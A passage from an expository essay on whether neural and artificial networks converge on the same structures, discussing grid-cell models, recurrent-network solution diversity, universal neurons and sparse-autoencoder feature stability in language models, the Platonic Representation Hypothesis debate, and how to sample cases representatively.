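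The two teams also disagreed about how much the width of the bumps matters. Sorscher and colleagues reported reliable grids for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while Schaeffer and colleagues had tested 8 to 20 centimetres and found that grids often disappeared. Schaeffer's team repeated its test with networks four times as large, to match the size of those Sorscher's team used, and got the same result.

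Schaeffer and colleagues object that researchers chose an output code because it produces grids and then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration. They say their complaint was never about fine-tuning. They point out that the highlights of the 2023 paper mention path integration and non-negative activity but not the code. This is a fair criticism of the emphasis, although the short summary beside those highlights does call "center-surround outputs" essential.

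### Where the argument stands in 2026

Dorrell and Whittington think sensitivity to settings is "clearly not fatal", because the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the ring of inhibition a bigger problem, because plain Gaussian bumps fit real place cells better, and many codes that are more realistic don't produce grids in these models.

However, they also show that path integration matters more than the rejoinder suggests. Hexagonal units form in the models without it, but they fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other, which doesn't happen in real modules. When the network also has to path-integrate, the units line up, so their shared orientation seems to depend on that task.

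Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are a good solution for a system that must path-integrate, encode position precisely and keep its activity low and non-negative. They know of only two models that produce several modules without having them built in. Dorrell helped to develop one. Schaeffer, a leading critic of the earlier models, helped to develop the other, which is now one of the most successful. It is still unclear which constraints are necessary, and no model reproduces all the main properties of grid cells.

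The review also contains evidence that path integration does not require grid cells. When plenty of units are available, place cells are the best code even for path integration. In two studies of ordinary recurrent networks with grid-like units, other units with striped activity patterns integrated the path, and the networks could do so without the grid-like units.

A newer model does not use simulated place cells. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what an animal will sense next from its movements and partly masked observations. Both grid-like and place-like units formed, although the networks received no location data. This answers the objection to the output code, but grids still depended on other design choices. In one network, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to three when Wang and colleagues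 removed the rule that each unit must be either excitatory or inhibitory, as neurons in the brain are.

The number of grid cells also depended on the definition. Of the network's 2,048 units, 58 (3 per cent) counted as grid cells at a grid-score threshold of 0.3, and 542 (26 per cent) at a threshold of 0.1. Across ten seeds, the number at the stricter threshold averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units barely changed. Wang and colleagues then tested 1,000 combinations of noise, masking and memory decay, using the looser threshold. Place cells formed in almost every combination, but grid-like patterns failed to form when too much of the input was masked. They ran each combination only once, with its own seed, so a single failure could be due to the settings or to chance.

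### Rates and reference classes

The two sides could include every run, agree on its result and count it correctly, yet still report very different rates. Suppose grids form in every network with a bump width between 11 and 13 centimetres and in no others. A sweep spread evenly over that range would find grids in 100 per cent of networks, while one spread evenly from 8 to 20 centimetres would find them in 17 per cent.

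The overall rate in any sweep is an average of the rates under different settings, weighted by how many runs the researchers gave to each:

overall rate = Σ (share of runs with a setting × rate for that setting)

Researchers can therefore move the overall rate anywhere between the lowest and the highest of these rates without hiding a single result. Training 100,000 networks instead of 11,000 would make the answer more precise, but it would still depend on the mixture. A rate means something only after we have settled which runs count as trials, and that depends on the claim:

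- If the claim is that path integration requires grid cells, every network that tracks position accurately is a trial. Thousands of them have no grid cells, so the claim is false.
- If the claim is that grids form when a network also has non-negative activity and a suitable output code, only networks that meet those conditions count. The theory of Sorscher and colleagues does much better on this test, though Schaeffer and colleagues still found many failures.
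- If the claim is about brains, the trials should be networks with the same constraints as a brain. Nobody has a full list of those constraints, so no existing sweep gives this rate.

A prediction that fails for a broad reference class may hold for a narrower one, but it then applies to fewer systems. Sorscher and colleagues can exclude the Gaussian runs when they test their theory, but the remaining successes are then not evidence that navigation in general leads to grid cells.

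### Shared dynamics in other tasks

In other sweeps, researchers have studied how networks compute instead of looking for one kind of unit. An early example is *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), for which Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 seeds for each of 96 combinations of settings.

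In one task, each of three inputs occasionally sent a signal of +1 or −1, and the network had to keep outputting the latest signal from each. The networks stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points, which are states that a network stays in, and returns to after a small disturbance, until a new signal arrives. Unstable fixed points between them directed the network from one stored combination to the next.

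The geometry of the networks' activity varied with their design and with how their units responded to input. In one of the other tasks, some trained networks were even closer to untrained ones than to each other by the standard measure of similarity. But the arrangement of fixed points was much the same across designs. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that properties like this depend mainly on the task, in which case we should expect them in brains too.

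However, their method could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so they discarded the less than 10 per cent that didn't have the most common number. The finding therefore holds for the large majority of networks. But the discarded networks are the ones most likely to have solved the task differently, and a claim of structural necessity depends on them. By contrast, the team had a good reason to leave one design out of their analysis of another task, because that design had failed to learn the task.

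Two years later, a smaller study, *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It began with networks of only two units, which had to move from one state to another by a set time. All of them solved the task, but some settled near the target, while others circled near it or passed through it at the right moment and then drifted away.

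Turner and colleagues then trained 400 plain recurrent networks to receive two pulses and produce a third after an equal delay. The networks solved the task in several ways, and the four most common solutions accounted for 93 per cent of the networks. The researchers also trained gated networks on the same task. The most common solution in one gated design had not appeared in any of the 400 plain networks.

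If we found zero cases in 400 plain networks, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of plain networks use that solution, but this would not show how common it is in other designs.

Turner and colleagues suspect that they found much more variety than the 2019 study because the tasks differed. The 2019 tasks required an informative output at every moment, whereas theirs required only one answer at the end, which leaves a network freer in what it does before then. They also tested their networks on inputs outside the training range, which revealed differences that were not visible during training.

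### What raises and lowers diversity

For *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including path integration, usually in groups of 50 that differed only in their random starting weights. They stopped training each network at a similar level of error, then measured how much the networks in a group differed in three respects.

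The measure for dynamics compared the rules that best predict how each network's activity changes from one moment to the next. The measure for weights compared the connections after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. The measure for behaviour was how much the networks' errors varied on trials longer than those in training.

| Change | Diversity of dynamics | Diversity of weights | Diversity of behaviour |
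|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Stronger feature learning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Larger network | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Penalties that favour simpler connections | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike only when feature learning was held constant. Larger networks ordinarily do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics more varied.

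The result in the first row supports what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions. It also resembles what Zelditch and colleagues found in squirrels, whose jaws converged mainly when the food was demanding. If the pattern holds more widely, claims of structural necessity should be more believable for hard tasks than for the simple ones researchers usually study.

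There are two reasons for caution. Huang and colleagues made tasks harder mostly by adding more copies of the same problem, but tasks can be hard in other ways. They also measured the average difference between networks, which can fall even if a few networks still use a completely different method.

The harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike, so whether a harder task leads to more convergence depends on whether we compare dynamics or weights. Convergence in Lenski's bacteria also depended on what was compared, because they repeatedly acquired different mutations in the same genes.

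### Solutions that training rarely finds

Even a count of every network ever trained would include only the solutions that training finds. Training usually starts from random weights and makes many small changes that each tend to reduce the error. Some solutions may work well but be very hard to reach this way.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for alternative solutions to three tasks for which earlier studies had repeatedly found one standard solution. One task, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had also used, was to add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. Qian and Pehlevan first trained 40 ordinary networks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 found the standard solution, in which the running total is a position along a line of fixed points.

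They then trained a new network with an extra penalty for resembling an ordinary one:

total penalty = error on the task + *λ* × similarity to the first network's activity

The number *λ* sets how heavily similarity counts. The similarity measure left out the part of the activity that directly produces the output, because any two networks that give the right answers must be similar in that part. A third network then had to differ from the first two.

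The new networks solved the task by keeping the information in oscillating activity instead of using the line of fixed points. On the task with three switches, one of them had no stable fixed points for the eight memories, although stable fixed points had looked universal in the 2019 sweep.

From the 40 matching networks, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 7 per cent of ordinary training runs produce something else. That limits the share of runs, but not the number of other solutions that exist. If ordinary training almost never reaches the oscillating solution, its inclusion probability is close to zero, and no realistic number of extra runs would reveal it. So a sweep can show that training strongly favours a structure, which helps predict what the next ordinary network will contain, but it can't show that the task requires that structure.

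The oscillating solution seems good enough to count as a divergent case. The ordinary networks usually performed better under the conditions they had trained on, and the alternative networks made small but noticeable errors on the switches, so the standard solution might be necessary for the very best performance. But one alternative network did better than the ordinary ones at adding up very noisy signals, and another did better at remembering an angle when the noise was high and the delay long. Since these were the hardest versions of the tasks, it is difficult to argue that the standard structure is necessary for doing them well.

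Natural selection can also be unable to reach a good solution, such as the muscular tail that Losos's swimming birds never evolved. Biologists can't easily remove such an obstacle to see what else would work, but researchers can change a network's training objective and see what other solutions it learns.

Ordinary training may also be a poor guide to the range of solutions in brains. Qian and Pehlevan cite work by Pagan and colleagues, who trained a large population of networks to make context-dependent decisions. The networks all fell in one corner of the range of solutions that would have fitted recordings from real brains.

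## Matching features and representations across models

Researchers can't train thousands of large language models in order to compare them, and each model has too many units for a person to inspect. They instead use a computer to match neurons or features across a few models and report the share that match. This avoids one source of bias in the circuits programme, because nobody has to recognise a feature before it is counted. It also supplies a denominator, the total number of neurons or features in the model. The share still depends on what counts as a match, which features are eligible and which models are available to compare.

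### What counts as a match

One method matches units whose responses to the same inputs are strongly correlated, as Li and colleagues did with image networks. In a language model, the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words). The other method compares directions in a network's activity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

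Cosines between feature directions are meaningful only within one model. The order of units in separately trained models is arbitrary, and the number of units may differ, so a direction in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. Researchers therefore generally use correlations to compare two models, and cosines to compare two dictionaries of features learned from the same model.

Both methods need a threshold. A common choice for cosines is 0.7, which accepts any angle up to about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02. Correlations between neurons need more care, because much of the neurons' activity depends on the same common words.

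### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, to give neurons the best chance of recurring. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

The best of tens of thousands of candidates will correlate with almost anything to some degree, so Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline. To calculate it, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of those neurons and looked for the best match again. For example, if a neuron's best correlations with the four copies average 0.80 and its best correlations with the random mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. They called a neuron universal if its excess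 correlation was above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled.

In a medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was also 1.3 per cent in a small model from another family, Pythia, and 4.2 per cent in a small GPT-2. Requiring agreement among five copies does not explain why these figures are so low, because the highest and lowest of a neuron's best correlations with the other four copies usually differed by only about 0.05.

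The networks may still share many more features than neurons. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may carry parts of features that another network spreads over different neurons. The universal neurons, by contrast, usually have a clear interpretation. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, some to a particular letter, and another to medical text.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used five copies of GPT-2, apparently the five small ones that Gurnee and colleagues had studied. The share of neurons that counted as universal depended heavily on the threshold. Three-quarters of the way through training, it was 11.3 per cent at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7 per cent at 0.5 and 2.4 per cent at 0.6.

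The follow-up also tested how much the neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons in this way, about 6 per cent of the total, changed the model's predictions substantially, whereas removing all the others changed them very little. However, the universal neurons in the first layer accounted for a disproportionate share of the effect, so those in later layers may matter much less.

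The rate of recurrence therefore depends on whether we count neurons or weight them by their effect. If 6 per cent of neurons recur and they account for 60 per cent of the effect on the output, the rate is 6 per cent by count and 60 per cent by effect. Conte and colleagues faced the same choice with genes, and weighted each gene by its share of the change in a trait. Weighting seems better for judging structural necessity, because a task is unlikely to require neurons that a model does well without.

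### Two dictionaries for one model

Comparing features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons adds a difficulty, because a sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network with its own random seed. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that this happens often. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) cite Paulo and Belrose's figure for large dictionaries as about 30 per cent of features matched across seeds. Venhoff and colleagues applied the same matching procedure to a dictionary of only 15 features, which described the kinds of sentence a model writes while reasoning. Across five seeds, an average of 93 per cent of the features (14 out of 15) matched.

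Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured how the share changes with dictionary size. They trained dictionaries on a Google text-embedding model, then retrained three of them with a new seed.

| Features in the dictionary | Features matched after a change of seed | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8 per cent |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0 per cent |
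| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5 per cent |

The share falls, but the number of matched features rises 38-fold. Peng and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model has a fixed stock of basic features, and that a small dictionary finds the most common ones in the data while a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. In support of this, about 70 per cent of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, and common features were more likely to have one. Someone who studied only the most common features would therefore report a higher share than someone who studied them all.

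Dictionary size also affects what a feature responds to. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, one feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, had separate features for these. A feature can disappear and return as dictionary size increases. A small dictionary had a feature for words beginning with "a", a medium one split it into features for words beginning with "ab", "ap" and so on, and the largest had both the general feature and the specific ones.

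### How often each feature reappears

Comparing two dictionaries gives an average match rate, which can hide large differences in how reliably individual features reappear. If 75 per cent of features match, every feature might have a 75 per cent chance of reappearing, or three-quarters of them might always reappear and the rest never. To tell these possibilities apart, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

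The average chance of reappearing was about 75 per cent, but relatively few features were near the average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. When they compared types of sparse autoencoder on this layer, 52 per cent of the standard type's features were stable and 10 per cent were unstable. (Their comparison of layers gives 45 and 8 per cent for the same layer and dictionary size.) If every feature had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing, almost no features would be stable or unstable.

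The effect of a larger dictionary on feature stability varied between layers. In an early layer of GPT-2, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the stable share from 34 to 39 per cent, while in a later layer the stable share fell from 48 to 43 per cent. In one layer of a Pythia model, the unstable share rose from 6 to 47 per cent.

Other settings also affect the share of stable features. Allowing 80 features to be active at once instead of 32 lowered it from 62 to 50 per cent. Peng and colleagues doubled this limit from 32 to 64 for their largest reseeded dictionary, which may account for part of the fall in their table. An older type of sparse autoencoder had 81 per cent stable features but reproduced the model's activity less accurately. The measured share of shared features therefore depends partly on the tool used to find them.

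### Different directions in the same plane

An unstable feature could be random noise, or it could be one of several ways to describe something real. For example, suppose one dictionary has three features in a plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three in the same plane, pointing at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can describe any point in the plane by adding non-negative amounts of two neighbouring features. But each feature is 60° from the nearest ones in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7. Comparing the dictionaries feature by feature would therefore miss that both span the same plane.

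Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable features in the others. The researchers then built an artificial dataset from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Sparse autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

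This shows that a shared plane is enough to produce unstable features, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of them.

Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they are active.

### Features that are easy to explain

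The work on circuits made it seem likely that features people can recognise would recur more often than others. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this, at least across dictionaries. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then tested whether the explanation predicted which passages would activate the feature. Stable features were 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score.

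The odds formula shows how much this could distort a report. With 52 per cent of features stable and 10 per cent unstable, there are about 5.3 stable features for each unstable one. If researchers reported only features with perfect scores, the odds would rise to about 24 to 1. With features of intermediate stability excluded from both figures, the stable share would rise from 84 to 96 per cent.

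Explanations of stable features tend to describe phrases or ideas, such as "so as to" and similar ways of stating a purpose, while those of unstable features more often describe spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". GPT-5 distinguished the two kinds of feature 88 per cent of the time when given only the explanations.

However, a feature can have a good explanation without being reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Many of its features still got high explanation scores, but few of them were stable. This suggests that the stable features of the ordinary GPT-2 come from its training.

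### Two models, each with its own dictionary

When researchers compare two models through sparse autoencoders, a mismatch can come from either the models or the dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary for model A and one for model B share 40 per cent of their features, while two dictionaries for model A share only 55 per cent. Then 45 per cent would have failed to match even if B had been an exact copy of A, so differences between the models cannot explain the whole 60 per cent mismatch. To separate the two sources, researchers need at least two dictionaries for each model.

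Peng and colleagues compared a Google model with one called Nemotron, using a dictionary of 131,072 features for each. They matched features by their activity on 89 million shared texts. About 11,000 features (8 per cent) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) at 0.5. The matches included features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch.

We can't tell from this how much the two models differ, because we don't know what share of features two full-size dictionaries trained on the same model would have in common. The largest dictionary that Peng and colleagues retrained with a new seed had 32,768 features, and they compared those dictionaries by cosine similarity rather than correlation. The GPT-2 neuron studies used no dictionaries, so their 1 to 5 per cent reflects differences between models, along with the limits of comparing single neurons.

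### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can compare whole representations, the patterns of activity that models produce for the same inputs, instead of matching features one by one. In 2024 Huh and colleagues used this approach to propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

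To test this, researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. Two kinds of measure are common:

- Neighbour overlap is local. For each picture, researchers find the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and check how many of their captions are among the language model's ten nearest to the matching caption.
- Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is global. It considers how similar every pair of inputs is in one model, and asks whether the same pairs are similar in the other.

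Huh and colleagues reported that similarity between vision and language models rose with capability. If this were true of capable systems in general, it would be strong evidence for universality, although the claim that similarity rises with capability is much weaker than the claim that it is structurally necessary.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger models can seem more alike by chance. One is width. When a model has many units compared with the number of inputs, CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated representations, and the score grows with the number of units. Width affects neighbour overlap much less. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, two unrelated models should share about 1 per cent of their neighbours, whatever their width.

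### The best of many layers

The second problem is that nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should correspond to which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score.

Suppose two unrelated models have two layers each, and the four pairs of layers between them score 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.12. The average is 0.10, but the researcher reports the highest score, 0.12. More layers give more chances of a high score. The table below assumes that chance scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

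| Layers in each model | Pairs of layers | Average score | Expected highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 576 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A plot of the highest score against depth would make unrelated models appear to converge. The effect is smaller in real networks because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 576 pairs give fewer than 576 independent chances at a high score. But the bias remains, and it favours deeper models, which also tend to be wider and more capable.

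Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. They pair the pictures with the wrong captions, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and record the highest. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score gets when there is no real relationship. The threshold is a value that the best score exceeds by chance only 5 per cent of the time, and they rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect score stays at 1:

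calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Negative values are set to zero. The threshold accounts for the search over layers because each shuffled score went through the same search. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar idea when they looked for the best match among random mixtures of neurons.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Correlations for other global measures fell similarly, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations matched those of the vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared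 local neighbourhoods.

### Could the calibration hide real agreement?

Two replies appeared within months. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, since neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network, then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this overlap also generally rose with capability. The trend weakened at both the local and global scales when the shared links also had to be similar in length.

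In the second reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues question the calibration. They point out that the threshold depends on the layers that score highest after shuffling, which may not be the layers that agree when the captions are correct. If larger models have a few layers with very high chance scores, those layers raise the threshold for the whole model.

For example, suppose the highest CKA score is 0.30 for a small language model and 0.35 for a large one, and both come from middle layers, which have a threshold of 0.05 when tested alone. Suppose other layers raise the overall threshold to 0.10 in the small model and 0.20 in the large one. The calibrated score then falls from 0.22 to 0.19 as the model grows. If we had chosen the middle layers in advance and used their own threshold, the calibrated score would have risen from 0.26 to 0.32.

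Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table below shows the trend in CKA with model size, averaged over vision models. A trend of 1 means that CKA always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
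| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance score grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

This is a good objection to treating the lost trend as evidence against global convergence. Gröger and colleagues designed their calibration to prevent false alarms, and a test that rarely gives false alarms can miss real agreement. But the reply does not establish global convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and three sizes have six possible orders, so a perfect trend would occur by chance one time in six. Shi and colleagues had also predicted a drop for Pythia that did not happen.

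The results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when extreme values were limited before rescaling, the method Huh and colleagues used, but fell with rescaling alone. Neighbour overlap has held up better than CKA under calibration, but data preparation still affects it.

Shi and colleagues also doubt that the linking measure reflects much about global structure. About 88 per cent of the links that two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour in one of the models, so the measure mostly repeats the local result. There were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but no clear evidence that their number increased with model size.

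### A rising trend from a low level

Even if neighbour overlap rises with capability, the models may still agree on very little. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap for 15 pairs of vision and language models on sets of up to 16,384 images, always using ten neighbours. The typical pair shared 9.1 per cent of neighbours with 256 images, but only 0.85 per cent with 16,384.

A larger set makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest images are closer together and harder to tell apart. Chance overlap also falls, from about 3.9 per cent to 0.06 per cent. So although the overlap shrank to less than a tenth of its original size, it rose relative to chance, from about twice the chance level to 14 times.

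Unlike the overlap between vision and language models, the overlap between Pythia models that differed only in their seed barely changed with the number of images. We can therefore infer little about how far a vision model and a language model agree from evidence that replicates of one design agree.

### Which models get compared

All these studies include only models that somebody trained successfully and made available. Selecting for success is fair when the claim is about systems that do a task well, but public models often share an architecture too. Gröger and colleagues compared three families of language models with five groups of vision models, and all of them were transformers. A structure they share might be required by language and vision, or it might be one that transformers tend to learn. Laboratories also copy designs that have worked for others, so two public models are rarely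 independent in the way that squid and vertebrates are.

Some models are closely related. OpenLLaMA, for instance, is a reproduction of LLaMA. Of the nine reasoning models that Venhoff and colleagues studied, four were trained on reasoning text from the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Counting them as four independent cases would be like counting each species of grazing squirrel as a separate origin of grazing. The 204 pairs in the Platonic comparison also overlap, because each language model appears in 17 of them, so any estimate of uncertainty has to correct for this.

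Training data are probably the most important thing that public models share. Language models learn from much of the same public text, including Wikipedia, which also supplied the pictures and captions in the Platonic comparison. Some of the vision models, such as CLIP, had already learned to connect pictures with language by training on captioned images. Agreement between a language model and a vision model that has seen no text, such as DINOv2, is better evidence for a shared model of reality.

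Shared training data alone could even make larger models more alike than smaller ones. Suppose developers draw training text at random from one pool. If two small models are each trained on 10 per cent of the pool, 10 per cent of each model's text will also be in the other's. If two large models are each trained on 60 per cent, the overlap is 60 per cent.

This can't be the whole explanation, because similarity to vision models rose with size even among the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text. But it could plausibly explain part of any trend across model families. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different collections of text, but always for the same underlying model, and found that between 26 and 59 per cent of features matched. A proper test would train the models themselves on separate data, which is expensive for large models and impossible for anyone who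 can only download finished ones.

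## How to draw a representative sample in each field

Downloading more public models or describing more resemblances between animals won't remove the biases in either collection. Researchers have to choose their cases before they know how those cases turned out. The same procedure works for species and for networks:

1. Define the task without mentioning the solution. "Gets all its food from the sea" is a task, but "swims with flippers" already includes part of the answer.
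2. List every eligible case, including cases that nobody has studied.
3. Draw cases from the list by a written rule, such as a random draw. If some kinds of case have a higher chance of selection, record those chances so that weighting can correct for them.
4. Decide what will count as the same structure before examining any case, with a numerical threshold if possible.
5. Give the scoring to people or programs that don't know which result would support the hypothesis.
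6. Keep a record of every case in the draw, including divergent cases, systems that failed at the task and cases that nobody could score.
7. Report the share of cases that have the structure, with a margin of error.

Conte and colleagues did part of this by writing down search rules for papers on gene reuse, but they listed published papers rather than lineages.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose that every case in a random sample has the structure. Exceptions may still exist, because a small sample can easily miss them. If a share *e* of all eligible cases are exceptions, the chance that *n* independent draws include none is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *e* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

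(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The shortcut works well for samples of about 30 or more but gives too high an upper limit for very small ones.

| Cases, all with the structure | Upper limit by the shortcut | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 10 | 30 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 30 | 10 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
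| 60 | 5 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

If 30 randomly drawn networks all have curve detectors, as many as one network in ten could still lack them. A single exception among the 30 would show that curve detectors are not strictly necessary, and would raise that upper limit to about 15 per cent.

The limit applies to a structure that researchers named in advance. Gerasimov and colleagues compared each feature in one dictionary with 95 other dictionaries. If a feature chosen beforehand matched in all 95, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 3 per cent. But a feature that fails to reappear 3 per cent of the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of matching in all 95. Anyone who searches 16,384 features for ones that match every time will probably find some that did so partly by luck.

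### Why related cases count for less

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Models from one family share a design and usually much of their training data, so a tenth model from the same family adds less than the first. Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. For families of *m* models each, it is:

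effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation within a family. When *r* is 0, knowing whether one member has the structure doesn't help predict whether the others do, and when it is 1, either all the members have it or none do.

A sample of 40 models in four families of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 within families, has an effective sample size of 40 ÷ 8.2, or about five. If all 40 models have the structure, the upper limit on exceptions is nearer to 45 per cent than to the 7 per cent that 40 independent models would give. Training more models in the same four families hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 4 ÷ 0.8, or five. Adding one model from each of ten new families would increase it by about ten.

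Researchers seldom know the correlation. If all 40 models have the structure, they can't estimate the correlation from these data because the structure doesn't vary within or between the families. They would have to use other structures that some models have and others lack.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how shared training, one source of relatedness, affects the diversity of models. They trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately with the data in different orders. The later the models separated, the less their predictions differed, and the loss of diversity followed a simple curve. Branching many models from one half-trained model therefore gives a large *n* for less compute than training each from scratch, but it doesn't give a large effective sample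 size.

### Precedents from cultures and languages

Anthropologists have known about this problem since 1889, when Edward Tylor presented statistics on the marriage customs of several hundred peoples. Francis Galton asked how many of those peoples had developed their customs independently, since some could have inherited them from a common ancestor or copied them from neighbours.

One solution is to limit the number of related cases in the sample. In 1969 the anthropologists George Murdock and Douglas White published the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies. They sorted the world's well-described societies into about 200 groups of similar cultures and picked at most one from each. They also tied each society to a particular place and date, so that researchers who coded different customs would be describing the same people. However, they preferred the best-described society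 in each group, so a society's chance of selection still depended on how much ethnographers had studied it.

Another solution is to keep the relatives in the sample and model how they are related. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025) does this for language universals, patterns that linguists expect to find across the world's languages. One proposed universal is that languages that put the verb at the end of the sentence usually put words like "in" and "for" after the noun.

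Verkerk and colleagues started from an archive of more than 2,000 proposed universals. They kept the if–then claims they could test with Grambank, a grammar database covering 2,430 languages, and broke these into 191 simple statements. They excluded claims about sounds and meanings because Grambank doesn't cover them. None of these selection rules depended on whether a claim was likely to be true. The tests covered more than 1,700 languages, according to the Max Planck Society's *Enduring patterns in the world's languages* (2025).

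| Test | Universals supported, out of 191 |
|---|---|
| Treating every language as independent | 174 (91 per cent) |
| Allowing for ancestry and geography | 89 (47 per cent) |
| Also finding that the two features evolved together | 60 (31 per cent) |

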